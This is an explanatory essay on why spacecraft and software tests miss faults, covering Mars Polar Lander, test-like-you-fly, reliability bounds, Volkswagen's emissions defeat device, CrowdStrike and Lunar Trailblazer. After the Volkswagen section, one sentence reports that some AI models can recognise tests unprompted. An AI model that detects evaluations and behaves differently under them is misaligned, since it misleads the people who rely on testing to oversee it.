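### Mars Polar Lander

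Mars Polar Lander, which was supposed to use the orbiter as a relay, reached Mars on December 3, 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The project was very short of money and spent it only on things that directly helped the lander land, so it had decided not to equip the lander to send data during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) therefore relies on design documents and ground tests. It concludes that the most probable cause was software that shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

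Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them off. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a moment. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, which contains the detailed findings on the software, explains what probably happened next:

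1. The software was already reading the sensors every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor signalled contact in two readings in a row, the software recorded a touchdown for that leg.
2. The leg stopped shaking and the sensor returned to normal, but the software did not erase the recorded touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were signalling contact too early. By then the sensor was behaving correctly, so it passed.
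4. The software now had a recorded touchdown from a sensor that had passed its check, and permission to shut off the engines, so it did.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. Without engines, it would have sped up to about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour) by the time it hit the ground, nine times the intended landing speed. Engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, later fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the recorded touchdown before each new check.

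Whether a jolt would have triggered the fault depended partly on how long the false signal lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits it was a matter of chance, with even odds at 15 milliseconds. In tests with the lander's own legs and with a development model, the average false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. JPL then unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one of the three legs gave a signal long enough to shut off the engines. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) quotes Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, as saying that the lander would have failed in four out of five such tests.

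The fault came from two sensible requirements. Sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the lander's software had to start reading the sensors well before it needed them. To guard against false signals, a second requirement said the software should not use the readings until the lander was close to the ground. This requirement was in the main requirements document, but someone left it out when copying the requirements into the software specification. It also didn't state that unfolding the legs could cause a false signal. The software testers worked from the specification, so they did not test whether the software ignored early readings or how it handled a false signal from the legs.

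Other people on the project did have the missing information. On June 16, 1997, a test of the legs showed the false signals. On June 30, a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there, and nobody mentioned the signals. JPL suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time. They may also not have known how the software used the sensors, in which case a signal lasting a few hundredths of a second would have seemed harmless.

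The best opportunity came on June 4, 1998, when the team unfolded the legs of the complete spacecraft with the touchdown software running. An error in a wiring diagram had led to the sensors being connected wrongly, so the software received no signals from them. The technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing and nothing happened. They corrected the wiring, pushed the feet again and got the right response, but they never unfolded the legs again. The second push confirmed that the wiring worked but did not test how the whole system behaved as the legs came down, which was the purpose of the original test. JPL says that repeating the unfolding might have revealed the fault.

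Other tests gave the team too much confidence. When testers simulated a sensor stuck in the "contact" position, the software correctly ignored it and landed safely. The testers did not simulate a sensor that signalled contact briefly and then recovered. JPL also counted more than 100 complete runs of the landing sequence in a test laboratory, over 55 of them in the two months before arrival. More runs would not have revealed the fault, because the project had no test case that included the brief false signal.

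After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything else that could go wrong. Before Mars Polar Lander's landing attempt, they listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. The fault finally appeared by accident, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown simulation button too early. He let go as soon as he noticed his mistake, and was surprised when the engines later shut off too soon.

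Investigators found a second software fault that the tests had missed. If the lander's radio receiver failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to a spare after landing. But it could not start the countdown to the switch until it had received a command through the broken receiver. In every test, engineers set up the receiver failure by sending the simulated lander commands after touchdown, which allowed the countdown to start. A real lander with a dead receiver would not have received those commands. A later sequence would have switched receivers a few days after landing, so this fault alone would probably not have ended the mission.

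No flight data confirm that the engines shut off early. JPL listed six other plausible causes, including a rock or steep slope at the landing site, fuel moving between the tanks and unbalancing the lander, and heat shield damage from a tiny meteoroid. It still had "little doubt" about the probable cause. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), written by Young's team, concludes more carefully that if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines, they almost certainly shut off too early. Ground tests support this conclusion well, but they cannot show that the lander got that far.

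Young's team blamed a shortage of money for much of the inadequate testing. The orbiter and the lander together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Mars Pathfinder alone, and the team thought the project needed at least 30 percent more. Many of Lockheed Martin's engineers worked 60 hours a week, and some worked 80. JPL also found that many important technical areas depended on one person, with no colleague to check the work. A bigger budget might not have led anyone to repeat the leg test, but it would have given people more time to notice that the test was still outstanding.

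The same launch carried two small probes, Deep Space 2, which were designed to hit the Martian surface at about 200 metres per second. They were never heard from either, and investigators could not identify the most likely cause. The project had cancelled an impact test of a complete probe with its power on, and senior managers at JPL and NASA had knowingly accepted the risk. Nobody had knowingly accepted the risk of the lander's incomplete leg test, because nobody realised it was incomplete. After both losses, JPL recommended returning to the rule "test as you fly" and telling senior managers about every exception.

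### Gaps, interfaces and interactions

Ariane 5 failed because of an environment gap, a difference between the conditions of testing and use. A part works within a certain range of conditions, and its designers rely on that range without always writing it down. When another project reuses the part outside that range, its good record is no longer evidence that it will work. Every successful Ariane 4 flight made the inertial unit look more reliable, but none could show what would happen at Ariane 5's speeds. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for engineers to identify every unstated assumption in the flight software about its input values, and to check these assumptions against the limits of the equipment.

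Mars Climate Orbiter was lost to an interface mismatch, in which two parts each work alone but use different units, formats, signs or precision where they meet. Testing each part separately cannot reveal this, because the author of each test is likely to make the same assumption as the author of the part. Even a test of the two together can miss it if it checks only that data get through, so testers need an independent source for what the final result should be. Such mismatches are easy to fix but can be fatal if missed. A wrong direction can be as damaging as a wrong unit. In 2025 NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer probe after software pointed the solar panels away from the Sun.

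If JPL is right, Mars Polar Lander failed because of an untested interaction, a combination of parts, settings or events that fails even though each was tested separately. Engineers cannot test every combination, and to choose which ones to test, they need to know about odd results from other teams' tests, even results that seemed harmless at the time. JPL therefore wanted the engineers responsible for a piece of equipment to attend reviews of any software that used it. It also wanted teams to rerun any important test spoiled by a setup mistake, and to repeat tests after any change to the hardware or software involved.

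The three mechanisms can also occur together. The orbiter's wrong units became fatal partly because they interacted with the unexpected number of thruster firings. The lander's laboratory runs had an environment gap because their simulated legs never produced a false signal.

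## 2000 to 2014: testing as you fly, and what no amount of testing can show

After the Mars losses, JPL wanted to revive the rule "test as you fly", but the rule gives teams no guidance on the parts of a flight that nobody can reproduce on the ground. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, turned the rule into a written procedure. Testing also has a harder limit, which two papers had described in 1993. For the most critical software, even a perfectly realistic test campaign would take longer than anyone could wait.

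### The test-like-you-fly process

White (2010) explains in *Test Like You Fly* that the procedure exists because many failed missions had met all their stated requirements. Engineers usually design a test to check one requirement, such as the sharpness of an image, and change one thing at a time so that they can see its effect. In flight, many things change at once, in a fixed order, over days or weeks. White and Tilney (2016), in *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide*, mention a programme that ran its test scripts in alphabetical order. Tests that imitate flight conditions are also often less realistic than they look. In an acoustic test, engineers expose the spacecraft to constant noise for 60 seconds, while a real ascent can take an hour and the noise keeps changing.

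White and Tilney divide the work into seven steps:

1. The team writes a timeline of the mission and marks the critical events, especially those that will happen for the first time in flight.
2. For each critical event, it works backwards from failure to the possible causes, including combinations of hardware, software and conditions.
3. It matches the events to possible tests and decides whether to run each test on a component, a subsystem or the whole spacecraft.
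4. An engineer with an overview of the mission plans the tests as a set and allocates the equipment.
5. The test designers work out each test in detail and list its exceptions, meaning every important way in which it differs from the flight.
6. The team runs the tests, if possible with the real operators and procedures, and checks that the resulting data are correct. Checking the size of the data files, a common shortcut, is not enough.
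7. If a possible fatal flaw remains that no test or analysis has ruled out, the team takes it to the programme's managers, who either pay for another way to check it or knowingly accept the risk.

White's earlier version includes a table for the third step. Each row is an event, such as separation from the rocket, and each column is a feature of the flight, such as timing or environment. The team fills each cell with "can", "can't" or "should". The sample table has "can't" for the environment in which the spacecraft first searches for the Sun.

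An exception may look trivial. In March 1999, NASA launched WIRE, a satellite with an infrared telescope cooled by solid hydrogen. Soon after it reached orbit, the telescope's cover came off too early, the hydrogen escaped, and the satellite tumbled out of control. White and Tilney trace this to a chip in the box that fired the explosive devices releasing the cover. If the chip had been off for several hours, its outputs were unpredictable for a few thousandths of a second after it came back on.

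Testers had switched the chip on and off many times, but never left it off for long enough. Their power supply also raised the voltage slowly, so the voltage was too low to close the relays during those first moments. When they tested the whole system, they replaced the explosives with a simulator that ignored the first 23 milliseconds of any signal, to protect the relay contacts, and the false signal ended within 14 milliseconds. The procedure's designers want someone to ask what flaw each such difference between test and flight could hide, and what else could reveal that flaw.

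White and Tilney also tell teams to ignore how unlikely a fatal flaw seems, because engineers would have rated the flaws that ended earlier missions as unlikely too. If a programme insists on a number, they suggest 50 percent, since the flaw either exists or does not. This makes little sense as a probability, because with ten independent possible flaws there would be a 99.9 percent chance that at least one was real. It is more useful as a rule that nobody may dismiss a possible fatal flaw just by calling it improbable.

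### NASA's version for Artemis

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, needs this kind of procedure because different organisations build its spacecraft and launch them separately, and some will connect for the first time in space. Before the first Artemis flight, engineers found many problems only when they assembled the real rocket, capsule and ground equipment at the launch site. They won't be able to find problems this way in spacecraft that first connect near the Moon.

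Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, describe a process that NASA began to develop after forming a team in November 2023. For each planned test, engineers compare the test with the flight and record every gap as an exception. They work out what the gap could mean for the crew and the mission, pass the risk to the programme's managers, and enter everything in a shared database. They also grade how realistic the hardware is:

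| Grade | What the engineers connect in the test |
|---|---|
| A | Flight hardware to flight hardware |
| B | Flight hardware to a high-fidelity emulator (a close imitation of the other spacecraft) |
| C | A high-fidelity emulator to one made from off-the-shelf parts |
| D | Two emulators made from off-the-shelf parts |

If managers reject an exception, the team has to change the test. Gill and colleagues warn that approving an exception does not make the gap less risky.

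NASA has no agency-wide standard for testing like you fly, and according to Gill and colleagues, programmes often accept the remaining risks near the end, when they have little time or money left to reduce them. Britton and Schaible (2011), in *Spacecraft Testing Programs*, heard similar complaints from 14 testing experts. Testing comes last, so managers cut it to make up for earlier delays. Managers may also be more optimistic about the tests than the engineers below them, partly because some technical details never reach them. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, but Mars Polar Lander's tight budget and unfinished leg test are consistent with them.

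The Artemis process usually leaves out requirements that engineers check by analysis or inspection. In 2004, NASA's Genesis capsule crashed in Utah with its samples of the solar wind, probably because the sensors that should have released its parachute were mounted sideways. Its designers had copied the circuit from an earlier capsule into a new layout. They checked the new layout by inspection because it was hard to test by spinning it. A process that looks for gaps in the planned tests could easily miss a decision to inspect a part instead of testing it.

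### Huygens and other successes

The European probe Huygens left Earth in October 1997 aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft. It was to parachute through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and send its data to a receiver on Cassini. Before launch, engineers had skipped a fully realistic test of this radio link, which would have required taking apart some of the equipment and recertifying it. Boris Smeds, an engineer at the European Space Agency, pressed for one during the flight. In February 2000, controllers used a large antenna at Goldstone, California, to send Cassini a signal like the one it would receive from Huygens.

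Cassini would be approaching Titan at about 5.5 kilometres per second, so the Doppler effect would compress the probe's signal slightly. When the controllers compressed the test signal in the same way, the receiver lost much of the data, a problem that an ordinary test signal would not have revealed. The receiver's designers had allowed for the change in radio frequency but not for the change in the data rate. Huygens would send about 8,000 bits per second, and the Doppler effect would raise the rate at which they arrived by only about 0.15 bits per second, but this was enough to make the receiver lose track of where each bit began.

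Nobody could repair the receiver from Earth, so ESA and NASA changed the flight plan. Cassini released Huygens later and passed Titan at a distance of about 60,000 kilometres instead of 1,200. This meant it flew mostly across the line to the probe instead of along it, which reduced the Doppler effect. Huygens landed in January 2005 and its data reached Earth, but about half of the pictures were lost because controllers had left out a command to switch on part of one of the two radio channels. The test in 2000 had checked how the receiver handled the signal, not the commands that controllers would send five years later.

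Realistic tests on the ground have also found faults that other tests missed. Before NASA launched the US laboratory module of the International Space Station in 2001, testers ran many of its activities at the same time, as the crew would in orbit, and the main computers crashed. According to Gill and colleagues, the earlier software tests had simulated the data traffic inaccurately. White and Tilney describe how a 72-hour rehearsal for a US Air Force payload stopped in the 68th hour because of software defects that all the earlier tests had missed.

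### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a team runs a realistic test n times and sees no failure. Let p be the probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

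(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the team would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in n trials. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test alone can't show that. For a machine that runs continuously, hours can take the place of trials. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had used a probability of one in a hundred billion, but even if the company had seen no fault in its 2,700 hours with the machine's software, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 900 hours.

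The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that the trials resemble real use. AI developers try to meet the second condition through deployment simulation, in which they run an unreleased model on recorded real conversations.

Some software has to be much more reliable than one failure in 3,000 trials. A common requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To show this rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take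 about 340,000 years with a single copy.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli also examined several ways around the problem.

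One way is to fix each bug as it appears, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use an answer only if at least two versions agree. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Independence is also hard to test for. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours,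 a year of testing has about a 92 percent chance of missing it. So even if Ariane 5's backup unit had run separately written software, nobody could have known in advance how much protection it gave.

Testing is more practical for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's demonstration takes about 16 months. But flight controls process ten or more inputs every second.

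Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, if it has run for T hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

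Littlewood and Strigini found no other evidence strong enough to justify that belief. If a company's development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning still leaves a one in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining such evidence helps, but not enough. They accepted that some complex products reach very high reliability. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable such products were only because they had used so many of them for so long.

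In March 1996, three months before the first Ariane 5 flight, Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, told an ESA workshop that nobody could yet soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their own earlier message was still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of testing, but engineers then had to trust the simulator and the program that decided whether each answer was right. They also complained that others had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do.

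Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disagreed with the more pessimistic readings. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. He thought quantification was unlikely to be practical in every case, so his argument is compatible with the 1993 results. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 failure-free trials would support that figure. Any further protection has to come from a separate safety system.

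### Testing combinations

The 3/n bound treats the product as a sealed box and the trials as random. Testers can do better if they know which settings might interact. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied reports of software failures and counted how many factors had to combine to cause each one. If a pump fails whenever its battery is low, that is one factor. If it fails only when the battery is low and the alarm is off, that is two. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors:

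| Number of factors | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |

No failure in these collections needed more than six factors. This suggests that testers can find most faults by covering every combination of a few settings at a time, rather than every combination of all of them.

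NIST's standard example is a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches, and each group of three has eight settings, which makes 47,872 three-way combinations. Every test sets all 34 switches, so it covers 5,984 of these combinations. A set of 33 carefully chosen tests covers all 47,872, and a set of 85 covers every four-way combination.

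If a fault depends on three switches or fewer, these 33 tests will trigger it, however rarely that combination occurs in normal use. But someone has to recognise the failure, and the relevant factor has to be on the list of settings. Covering all the settings of Ariane 5's inertial unit would not have helped if the rocket's trajectory was not one of them. For a continuous quantity such as speed, testers have to pick a few values, and they may miss the one that matters. A list of settings also leaves out order and timing, so tests based on it would not have exposed the Therac-25's eight-second fault unless someone had thought to include editing speed. A product that accepts ordinary language has no complete list of settings.

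The NIST figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because they come from failures that people noticed and could explain. A failure that needs eight factors is rare and hard to diagnose, so it is less likely to appear in such reports.

### Better tests or safer designs

Engineers disagree about how to respond to these limits. White and Tilney want tests to resemble the mission more closely. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, wants engineers to argue for safety mainly from the design, after a systematic search for hazards. In her view, reliability and safety are different, because an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors, for example, worked as expected.

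Her method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the accident that engineers want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and ask when each command would be dangerous. For the lander, the command "stop the engines" is dangerous if the lander is still in the air, because it would crash. The engineers look for anything that could cause the software to give that command too early, such as a false signal from a leg, and change the design so that it can't. They don't have to estimate how likely the signal is or wait for it to appear in a test.

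Two American space probes show the advantage of a protective design. Clementine, a lunar probe launched in 1994, ran out of fuel because its computer froze just after turning on a thruster, and the program that should have stopped the thruster was on the same computer. Engineers on a later asteroid probe, NEAR, put this protection in separate hardware. When NEAR had a similar computer failure, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the hardware cut off each firing and the probe survived. The engineers had not needed to predict or reproduce the software fault.

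*Design for Validation* takes the related position that engineers should build only systems they can rigorously check, and should not let safety depend on quantities they cannot measure accurately. It quotes Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified.

Design analysis can fail too, because it depends on what engineers think of and believe. Ariane's programmers analysed which variables could overflow and wrongly decided that the horizontal bias was safe. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, JPL's experts listed a false touchdown signal as a danger, but a description of the design reassured them. Repeating the leg test might have shown that the design didn't prevent this danger.

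Some engineers also object to putting probabilities on design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that practitioners they respected called it "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion" and wanted better working practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two sets of practices means asking which leads to fewer accidents, and this is a question about probability. They also found little evidence to answer it. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

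The two approaches overlap. The second step of White and Tilney's procedure is a hazard analysis, and they accept other evidence where a realistic test is impossible. Leveson has the stronger case where a failure must be rarer than any practical number of trials can show, because protection then has to come from the design. Tests are better at finding mistakes that nobody has imagined, such as a file in the wrong units.

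### The hindsight objection

These lessons come largely from accidents, which are a biased sample. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board remarked that the project's reviews had dealt with thousands of problems. Suppose a test campaign finds 4,995 of 5,000 faults. An inquiry will examine one of the other five, and the test that would have caught it will seem obvious. Before the flight, that test was one of many the team might have added, each of which would have taken time and money.

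A better measure is how many faults realistic tests find on missions that weren't chosen for having failed. White and Tilney report on 50 end-to-end tests of 23 spacecraft, which engineers ran after checking the requirements. By the figures in their table, the tests found an average of about 3.5 faults each that were serious enough to cut short or reduce the mission. The average was nine for New Horizons, the probe that later flew past Pluto, and 2.6 for a group of 20 European spacecraft. So ordinary testing regularly misses serious faults, and realistic tests find some of them. The figures do not show whether spending the same money on more reviews or ordinary tests would have found as many.

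Chance is also a poor excuse for most of the failures between 1985 and 1999. Excellent testing can miss a fault that appears once in a million hours, but most of these faults were not rare in real use. The Ariane software failed whenever engineers ran it with the real trajectory, every thruster file from Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software had the wrong units, and the Patriot's clock drifted on every long run. A single trial under the right conditions could have exposed each fault. Without those conditions, thousands more trials would have lowered the 3/n bound but revealed none of the faults.

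## 2014 to 2026: failures after the lessons were written down

By 2014, the inquiries into Ariane 5 and the Mars probes were more than a decade old, and "test like you fly" had become a written procedure. Serious faults still got through test campaigns. Sometimes nobody had thought of the test that would have found the fault. In other cases, engineers had planned the right test but not finished it, or had seen the fault and launched anyway. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions while they ran.

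### Volkswagen

Regulators test a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, known to every manufacturer, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable from car to car, but it also lets a car's computer recognise the test.

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests from the car's speed, the time the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the car runs on rollers, follows a published speed schedule for a set time and doesn't need to be steered. If the signals matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental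 Protection Agency (EPA). These gases harm the lungs and help to form smog. US law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

The evidence came from a study that was not designed to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down a mountain (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory.

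| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | about 40 percent of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | no laboratory test | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The university's news service, WVU Today (2015), later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

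The laboratory results were as important as the road results because they helped rule out a worn part as the cause of the high road readings. The same two cars passed in the laboratory, and a scan of their computers had shown no faults. The engines were also warm on the road, which should have lowered their emissions, because a diesel pollutes most just after a cold start.

Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, told WVU Today (2017) that a factor of three or four would not have surprised the team, but a factor of 20 indicated a different strategy for controlling emissions. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

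The choice of route also affected the results. The team drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged about six times the limit. But on flat stretches in cruise control at 120 kilometres per hour, its emissions stayed below the limit. Researchers who had tested it only on a level highway might have concluded that it met the limit. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not show why the emissions rose.

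The cause was deliberate. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts, and the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes a long-running scheme involving about 590,000 cars in the US. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports prosecutors' allegation that the company improved the software in 2014. Volkswagen told customers that an update would fix a problem behind their warranty claims. According to the indictment, the update made the software read the steering wheel's angle so that it could recognise tests more accurately. The update was also meant to reduce strain on the emissions controls, which suggests that the older version had sometimes left them fully on in normal driving.

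Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing the official emissions test however many times it was run. Contag, Li and colleagues found the cheating code in the cars' engine computers. In *How They Did It*, they blame regulators' tests for measuring only what came out of the exhaust pipe, without examining the software, and for doing so in a standard way. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that dynamometer testing "is just not enough anymore". In September 2015 the EPA began to screen cars for defeat devices as well. This screening has to vary, because a manufacturer could program its software to recognise any test that always took the same form.

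Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise a test. Some AI models can now do so without anyone having programmed them to.

### CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Its software, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts. A fault there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor at length and put it through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, it sent out files of new detection rules, which it treated as data rather than code.

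CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company had added a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file gave this type of rule 21 fields, each to be compared with one piece of information about what the computer was doing, but the sensor supplied only 20 pieces.

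The mismatch stayed hidden because a field can contain a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything. If the 21st field holds a wildcard, the program has no need to look up the 21st value, so it makes no difference that the value is missing. The fault got through in four stages:

1. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on the new type of rule. Whoever chose the data had put a wildcard in the 21st field every time, so all 12 passed. The company also ran a stress test with a rule designed to match any value, and it passed too.
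2. Over the following months, CrowdStrike sent out several rules of this type. They all had a wildcard in the 21st field and worked normally.
3. On July 19 it released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked them against the definitions file, found the expected 21 fields, and approved them.
4. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

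This was an interface mismatch like the one that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter, and the check had the same weakness as Hubble's null corrector. The validator and the people who wrote the rules both took the number 21 from the same file, so the validator could only confirm that the rules matched the file. It never ran the rules in the sensor, the only place where the missing value mattered.

The fault depended on a single field, so finding it did not require testing all of the roughly two million combinations of wildcards and specific patterns that 21 fields allow. A set of 21 tests, each with a specific pattern in a different field, would have included the one that caused the crash. CrowdStrike now tests every field this way. The months of normal operation were no better evidence than the 12 test cases, because none of the earlier rules used the 21st value either.

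The company also had not released the rules in stages. Computers crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, so releasing the rules to a small group first would probably have revealed the problem quickly. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, which protects against miscounts that nobody has thought to test for.

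### Lunar Trailblazer

NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe, on February 26, 2025, to map water on the Moon. Controllers lost contact with it the next day. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, Caltech led the mission, and JPL managed the project. In NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), a board led by Angela Melito blames an error in pointing the solar panels, combined with many mistaken actions by the software meant to protect the spacecraft. NPR made the findings public in *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), after a freedom of information request.

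#### The sign error

Each panel turned on a motorised joint. Engineers use the right-hand rule to agree which direction of turn is positive. If the right thumb points along the axis, the fingers curl in the positive direction. The document that described the joints had the axis pointing into the spacecraft, which made clockwise positive. The engineers who wrote the pointing commands had it pointing out, which made counter-clockwise positive. If a panel has to turn 90 degrees clockwise to face the Sun, the wrong sign turns it 90 degrees the other way and leaves it facing directly away from the Sun, as Lunar Trailblazer's panels were.

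Lockheed Martin's engineers had tested the joints by sending commands to the motors and recording the movement, which matched the document. Someone noticed that the two panels turned in opposite directions, but the team closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. The test could not show whether the people who wrote the flight commands had also followed the document.

A phasing test would have shown this. In such a test, engineers run the real flight software, let it command the panels, and check that the panels turn towards where the Sun would be. The project had listed this test as one it must not drop. But the team tested the panels without the final software and flight commands, so it never completed an end-to-end phasing test. According to NASA's board, the project didn't recognize this as an exception to the rule "test like you fly", and the incomplete test never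 appeared on a list of risks.

The team had one more chance to catch the flaw just before the spacecraft left for the launch site, when they loaded a new configuration for safe mode, the minimal state a spacecraft enters when something goes wrong. They ran a shortened rehearsal, but the spacecraft was already attached to other hardware and the panels could not move.

White and Tilney's figure of 50 percent for any possible fatal flaw is a fair estimate for a sign error. Two groups that choose a sign convention independently may well disagree about half the time.

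#### How the faults combined

The board thought that controllers could have recovered from any one of the faults if they had had enough time. Together, the faults drained the battery:

1. Software that guarded against excessive voltage had its limit set too low, so it reacted when nothing was wrong. A power specialist had worked out the correct limit before launch, but nobody put it into the software.
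2. The power supply reset itself and the computer restarted. Engineers had seen similar resets on the ground.
3. Safe mode used the commands with the wrong sign and turned the panels away from the Sun.
4. The voltage software reacted again. It should have stopped the safe-mode commands first but failed to do so, and the two sets of commands collided and caused another restart.
5. Controllers discovered the pointing error and corrected it, but they did not change the copy in permanent memory. After each later reset, the panels went back to the wrong position.
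6. The resets also left the radio wrongly configured. For about four hours, controllers could detect the spacecraft's signal but could not send it the corrections they had prepared. When the radio finally started up properly, the battery was so low that the power failed within five minutes.

Protective hardware had saved the asteroid probe NEAR from an untested fault. Lunar Trailblazer's protective software instead contributed to the spacecraft's loss, because it was complicated and the team had barely tested it. They had the time and money to test only some of the difficult cases.

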